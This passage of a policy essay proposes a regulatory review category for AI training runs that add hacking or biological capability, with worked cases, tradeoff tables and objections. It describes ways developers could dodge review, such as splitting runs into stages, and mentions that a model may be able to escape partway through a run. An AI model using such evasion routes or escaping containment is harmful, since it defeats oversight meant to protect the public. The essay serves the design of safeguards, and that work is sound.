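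A fixed baseline also stops a developer from avoiding review by splitting a training run into stages. Suppose the limit is 10 points and a developer wants to gain 12. It could train in three stages of 4 points each, and none would reach the limit if the reviewer compared each stage only with the one before. If the reviewer instead compares each stage with the last reviewed version, the gains are 4, 8 and 12, so the third stage goes to review.

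The count should continue when a model changes hands. None of the five proposals has such a rule, but Bloomfield and colleagues noted in 2024 that oversight must account for fine-tuning after release. Within weeks of the publication of Evo, a predecessor of Evo 2, other scientists had fine-tuned it on viruses that infect people. They used a benign family of viruses, but they showed how easily someone could add what the developer left out. A company that downloads a model would need to know its history to apply the rule, so the regulator would have to keep a public register of reviewed models and their scores.

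Forecasts will sometimes be wrong, so the developer would also have to report unexpected results. Before the run, it would state a range for the final score. If a checkpoint scored above that range, or a run that had not been reviewed turned out to qualify for review, the developer would halt training and notify the regulator within 24 hours, as biologists must when research may have become DGOF. A developer could try to avoid halts by forecasting a very high score, but it would then have to install barriers strong enough for such a model from the start, which gives it a reason to forecast honestly.

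Finally, the category needs exemptions, or it would cover thousands of harmless projects. A run would be exempt as small if its model was expected to remain weaker than the baseline for new general models. This exemption would depend on capability rather than computing, since runs that use little computing can produce dangerous models. A run would count as purely defensive if its grader rewarded only finding or repairing flaws and never a successful attack. Such a run would be exempt from the purpose trigger but not from the limit on gains, because the improvements that made Claude Mythos Preview better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

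### The five cases under such a category

The table uses invented scores out of 100 to show how the rules would work. The limit on gains is 10 points, and the strongest reviewed model that attackers can use scores 40. Case D has its own scale because skill at predicting mutations can't be compared with skill at hacking.

| Case | Baseline | Forecast | Measured | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
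| A: retraining gpt-oss to measure its hacking risk | 32 | 32–45 | 34 | Purpose | Reviewed, but the gain is tiny |
| B: training a hacking tool for defenders | 70 | 71–79 | 76 | Purpose | Reviewed, although the gain is below the limit |
| C: hacking ability from general training | 40 | 46–55 | 72 | Forecast gain | Reviewed, then halted when a checkpoint passes 55 |
| D: a model trained on human viruses | 40 | 45–65 | 60 | Input | Reviewed, with the real danger still uncertain |
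| E: better tools for the same weights | 38 | None | 52 | None | Not reviewed |

Case A is a false alarm because the developer sets out to make the model dangerous but barely succeeds. The review therefore delays useful safety research for little benefit. A short review that checks only the containment and what will happen to the weights afterwards would be better than exempting runs meant to measure risk, since any developer could describe an offensive run as a measurement.

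The category would miss Case E, in which better tools add 14 points. A gain that size would have triggered a review if it had come from training, but here there is no training run to review. Extending the category to every new tool would bring in a large part of ordinary software development. Coordinated reporting fits this case better. Whoever discovers the improvement could alert the central office, which could warn defenders even if nobody could recall the weights.

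In case C, the first review would approve barriers suitable for a model that scores up to 55. The duty to report then matters more than the original decision, because it stops the run before the model scores well above 55. This works only if the developer tests checkpoints often enough.

The limit of 10 points is arbitrary, and moving it would exchange one kind of error for the other. Suppose that forecast errors follow a bell curve and that about two-thirds of forecasts fall within 6 points of the true gain. In one year, developers plan 20 dangerous runs, which each add 12 points, and 500 harmless ones, which each add 3. If the forecast alone decides which runs go to review, then:

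| Limit on forecast gain | Dangerous runs missed, out of 20 | Harmless runs reviewed, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 185 |
| 7.5 points | 5 | 113 |
| 10 points | 7 | 61 |

A regulator with few reviewers might prefer the highest limit and rely on later tests to catch the seven dangerous runs. That is reasonable if every developer already has strong barriers. If some do not, the lower limit is safer, because a model that qualifies halfway through a run may already be able to escape.

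### Objections and replies

Critics could say that "offensive capability" is as vague as the phrases that have troubled biologists. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier dual-use policies for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated", yet their own data levels use the same words. They propose that the Pathogen Data Board replace those words with rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities.

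A regulator could make the category for AI similarly concrete. Reviewers can check whether a grader rewards break-ins and whether a dataset appears on a list. The measured gain is harder to define because someone must choose the tests and set the limit, but two reviewers who used the same tests should get similar results. But precise rules become outdated, and developers learn to work around them. The 2026 biological policy requires officials to review it at least every four years, which would be far too slow for a list of hacking tests.

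Grinbaum and Adomaitis warn that less established researchers may struggle to comply with strict dual-use rules. The purpose trigger would affect university security teams more than most researchers because they often study attacks. The exemption for small runs should spare much of their work, since they usually start from public models and rarely produce models as capable as the strongest ones. A team that fine-tuned an ordinary open-weight model on a few dozen hacking examples would probably only need to keep a record of its tests.

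Some valuable research would still need approval, such as the experiment on viral proteins, in which Maiwald and colleagues trained models on data that a regulator might list. They published their findings but did not release the weights, the fine-tuning code, or the filtered and withheld data, which suggests that a reviewer could approve such work on similar terms. The speed of review would matter as much as the decision. The NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months, and scientists have complained that some of their decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines and an appeal to an independent body, and a category for AI should have both.

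**Review would give large firms an advantage.** A review costs about the same whether the training run is large or small. If preparing for one costs $200,000 (an invented figure), that adds 0.2% to the cost of a $100 million run but triples the cost of a $100,000 run. Large companies also already have lawyers, testers and secure computers. A start-up might abandon a useful security tool that a large competitor could easily take through review.

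Public money can reduce this advantage. Under the data framework, Congress would pay for a shared secure research environment so that small laboratories could comply, and user fees would cover part of the running costs. A regulator could also supply standard tests and charge developers according to their size. Controls on data might even help small developers, because Bloomfield and colleagues expect less reason to restrict open models if attackers could not get the data to retrain them. But a rule that covers only new data favours anyone who already has old data. Large firms would keep some advantage, and it would be greatest if the limit on gains were so low that ordinary products needed review.

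**Work moving abroad.** Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that rules in one country may not prevent misuse in another, but for biological models, a few governments could cover much of the field. Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications about such models in 2024. Of these, 58% had an author in the United States, and 83% had one in the United States, Britain, China or Germany. Of the 20 models that used the most computing power, 18 had an American author. The figures are two years old and count authors rather than training locations, but they suggest that an agreement would not need to include every country at first.

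The objection is stronger for hacking. The Chinese developer Z.ai has already trained an open-weight model to find software flaws, so an American rule would not keep that ability from attackers. The rule would still reduce the chance that attackers steal or copy a more capable model from an American developer, which matters as long as American models are several months ahead. That benefit would disappear if a strict rule drove the leading developers to another country. A government can limit this risk by reviewing few runs and deciding quickly. Its reviewers can also test foreign open-weight models without anyone's permission, but it would need the cooperation of a foreign developer's government to stop that developer from training such a model.
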